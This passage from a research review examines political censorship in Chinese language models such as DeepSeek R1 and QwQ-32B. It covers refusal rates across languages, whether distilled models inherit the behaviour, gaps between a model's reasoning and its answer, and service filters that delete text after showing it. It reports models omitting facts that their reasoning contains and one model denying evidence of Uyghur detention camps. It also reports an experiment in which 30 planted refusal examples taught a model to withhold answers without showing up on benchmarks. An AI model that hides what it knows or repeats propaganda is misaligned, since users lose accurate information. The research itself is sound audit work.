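The third step removes subjects that make models cautious in general. It could also remove political subjects that American models avoid, so the set may miss restrictions that R1 shares with them.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories to compare subjects more fairly than this selected set allows. R1 withheld answers to all 30 questions in 66 categories. Even in the least restricted category, the Great Leap Forward, it withheld answers to two-thirds. The high rate in English is therefore not just a result of how the researchers chose their prompts, although they apparently didn't check whether other models would also refuse the new questions.

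The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the original set into three languages. R1 withheld answers to 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. These rates are not comparable with the 100% in English, because a prompt entered the set only if R1 withheld an answer in English. Even if R1 withheld an answer to each prompt 80% of the time in both English and Korean, the recorded rates would be 100% in English and about 80% in Korean.

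The comparison between Chinese and Farsi is safer because neither language was used to choose the prompts. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the 38-point difference may reflect how much attention DeepSeek gave each language when it trained R1 to withhold answers. But they had no control prompts in Farsi, and they don't report how accurately their judge model classified Farsi answers. Asking R1 the 2,880 new questions in all four languages would allow a fair comparison with English.

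R1 probably acquired the restrictions that persist outside DeepSeek's service after pretraining. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which withheld answers to only 13.4% of the same prompts. The difference is exaggerated because the prompts were chosen from those R1 wouldn't answer, but SpeechMap's results for successive DeepSeek models also suggest that the restrictions came from later training.

### What derived models inherit

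DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. These were versions of Qwen and Llama trained on about 800,000 examples. They withheld answers to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts, so they inherited almost none of R1's withholding.

Two other papers misreport this result. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* describes the behaviour as transferring to models distilled from R1. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), a separate study of R1, attributes the high rates that Naseh and colleagues found to the distilled models, although R1 itself produced them.

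A derived model can still learn to withhold answers if its training data includes enough examples of this. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, then trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. The model withheld answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to withhold answers about other subjects sensitive in China. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem.

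Derived models need their own tests because they can answer differently from the models they are based on. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes one case in which a DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

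A local copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues found the same model much stricter on its official website, but they give no refusal rate there. A filter or a system prompt could explain the difference.

### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, a lack of information can't explain the omission.

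Qiu and colleagues used this method on R1 in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times and asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each as a social issue in China. They added 20 less sensitive topics, such as global warming and the assassination of Shinzo Abe.

The API returned an error for four of the 646 prompts and an empty reply for eight. For each of the other 634, the researchers calculated a relevance score:

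relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

In 72 cases, about 11%, the score was zero because the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. This happened more often for specific events than for general issues. The rates were highest for questions about law enforcement, politics and history, while questions about the environment and technology had no withheld answers.

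None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero, but there would be about a 9% chance of this even if their true rate were also 11%. The scores as a whole are better evidence, since they were significantly lower for the sensitive topics.

Matching words is a crude way to find omissions. An answer can score zero if it uses a synonym for the topic, or 100 if it names the topic but only repeats an official slogan. R1's stock reply about Taiwan mentions Taiwan several times, so this method would not flag it.

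To find what R1's answers left out, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to V3, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written, and listed the words that appeared only in V3's reply. For questions about events, "transparency" was missing from R1's answers on 52 topics and "fact" on 58. For general issues, "government" was missing on 66 topics and "leader" on 65. R1 also used "innovation", "enhance" and other words common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, more often than V3 did.

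Qiu and colleagues conclude that R1 suppresses references to accountability and sometimes repeats the language of propaganda. The word lists only weakly support this. V3 itself withholds some political information, so its replies are a poor standard for a complete answer. V3 may also have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering the original question. That would explain why the most common missing words include "comment", "suggestion", "improve" and "objective", which are typical of feedback on writing.

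These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues. In their tests, R1 withheld answers to nearly all the Chinese prompts, and it typically left its reasoning blank when it did so. In the later study, R1 wrote relevant reasoning for all 634 prompts that received a reply, although both teams drew their topics from the same archive. One reason may be that Naseh and colleagues had selected prompts that R1 was known to avoid. The wording of the requests and DeepSeek's API settings may also have mattered. Running both sets of prompts through both routes would help explain the conflict.

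### Why visible reasoning can mislead

A model's reasoning and answer can disagree even when no filter intervenes. Naseh and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square. Its reasoning included the dates of the crackdown and the fact that many people died, but the model then refused to provide a summary. The researchers ran the model outside the company's service, so its own training must have produced both the account and the refusal.

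The reasoning is also an unreliable record of why the model refused. The model generates it as it does any other text, and may leave out whatever influenced its answer. In the Tiananmen example, the model writes that the user "specified 'Deepseek' in their query", although the question did not mention DeepSeek. It also gives political sensitivity as the reason for refusing. This may be true, but a model trained to refuse could learn to write that explanation whatever caused the refusal.

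Visible reasoning is therefore better evidence of what information a model can produce than of why the model withholds it. Someone still has to check the information, because a model can invent facts in its reasoning as easily as in its answer.

Qiu and colleagues used only Chinese prompts, so their study doesn't measure a language gap. Their method could measure one if researchers also asked the questions in a second language, such as English, and recorded whether each required fact appeared in the reasoning, the answer or both. If a fact appears in the reasoning in both languages but only in the English answer, a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why the Chinese answer omits it.

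### Text that appears and then disappears

Filters leave different traces depending on where they act. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They found blocking when the user sends a question, during a web search and while the answer is arriving. In the last two cases, the text can reach the user's device before the service hides it.

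Repeating a question can help show which kind of filter is responsible. According to Lantern's summary of the study, every service except Baidu-Chat relied heavily on filters that check the question. These blocked the same questions in all five attempts, in both Simplified and Traditional characters. Filters that check the answer were much less consistent, blocking only 29 of 349 affected questions every time, probably because the model words its answer differently on each attempt. A model can also refuse the same question every time, so consistency alone doesn't prove that a filter is responsible.

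The test that AIthropology Lab ran in Spanish and Chinese on the night of 17 November 2026 shows how this can look to a user. One of the six questions, which the testers asked DeepSeek in Spanish, was whether Chinese social media platforms such as Weibo remove feminists' posts or close their accounts.

DeepSeek's app displayed its reasoning as it worked. It found 29 search results and opened five pages, including reports about accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism". It began to summarise them and noted that China's internet regulator had targeted "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. The testers saved this text a few seconds after asking the question. When they looked again, it had been replaced by a single line saying that the question was beyond DeepSeek's current scope. In their slides, Ablove and colleagues list the same line as a sign that the service blocked the answer,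 not that the model refused.

DeepSeek had already found and summarised relevant information, so neither ignorance nor poor Spanish is a convincing explanation. AIthropology Lab also checked the claim about "extreme feminism" against a January 2025 announcement by the regulator and found it accurate. The text that disappeared was reasoning, not a finished answer, so nobody knows what DeepSeek would have told the user.

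A test through the API would miss a deletion in the app. The API also has filters, as the errors that Qiu and colleagues received show, but they may not block the same questions as the app's. To record deletions in the app, researchers need to capture the screen from the moment they send a question.

This is one observation from one night, and filters that check answers are inconsistent. It shows that text can disappear after a question in Spanish, but not whether this happens more or less often than after one in Chinese. Asking the question 20 times in each language while recording the screen would give a first estimate of the difference.

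### Does refusal training carry over between languages?

A language gap in the weights could arise if a developer trained the model to refuse in one language and the behaviour only partly carried over to others. Some indirect evidence for this comes from NIST, which found Kimi K2 Thinking about as restricted in Chinese as the May 2025 version of R1, the most restricted Chinese model it had tested, but much less restricted in the other three languages.

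CEIAS found a similar pattern when it asked Chinese models about the politics of other countries. On sensitive subjects, Kimi switched to the Communist Party's messages in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four, whichever country the question concerned. In English, 24% of answers made significant use of the party's framing, and changing the language more than doubled that share. The tendency to repeat official positions seems to extend readily from questions about China to questions about other countries, but it varies more between languages.

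But the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused most political requests about China when the requests were in English. Training might transfer between languages well for one kind of request and badly for another, or developers may have trained these models in English as well.

None of these results measures transfer directly, because outsiders don't know which languages the developers used for this training. Researchers could measure it by extending Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment. They could train one copy of a small model on 30 English examples of withheld answers and another on the same examples in Chinese, then test both in English, Chinese and Farsi. If the English-trained copy withheld 95% of answers in English and 40% in Farsi, the behaviour would have transferred only partly. A third copy, trained on ordinary answers about Taiwan, would show how often the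 model withholds answers without this training.

### Weaker language ability as another explanation

A model may also behave differently because it has learned less from text in one language. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude's Values Are Different Depending on Which Language You're Using*, describes Anthropic's analysis of 309,815 conversations with three Claude models. Its researchers write that imbalances in the amount and content of training text could lead Claude to express different values in different languages. Pearl notes that they give no specific examples of inconsistent moral reasoning, and the analysis did not focus on political refusals. Still, such imbalances could create gaps between languages without anyone training a model to refuse in a particular one.

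Weak ability in a language can make a model refuse more or less often. It may have caused some of the Arabic refusals that Noels and colleagues recorded, but a model may also answer a question in Farsi because it fails to recognise that the subject is forbidden. R1's lower refusal rate in Farsi could therefore come from weaker comprehension as well as from less training to withhold answers in that language.

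Comprehension checks can help separate these explanations. For each political question, researchers can ask the model in a separate conversation to restate the question, then to answer a harmless question about the same person or event. If the model can describe in Farsi Gao Yu's career as a journalist but won't say why she was arrested, it evidently has information about her. It may still lack information about the arrest, so researchers can also test a version of the question that includes the missing fact.

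Researchers can then recalculate the gap using only the prompts that passed the comprehension checks in both languages. If a 15-point gap shrinks to 2 points, weak comprehension probably explains most of it. If it stays near 15, training or a filter is more likely to be the cause. Prompts about famous subjects such as Tiananmen are more likely to pass the checks and also more likely to be restricted, so researchers should compare the two gaps separately for well-known and obscure subjects.
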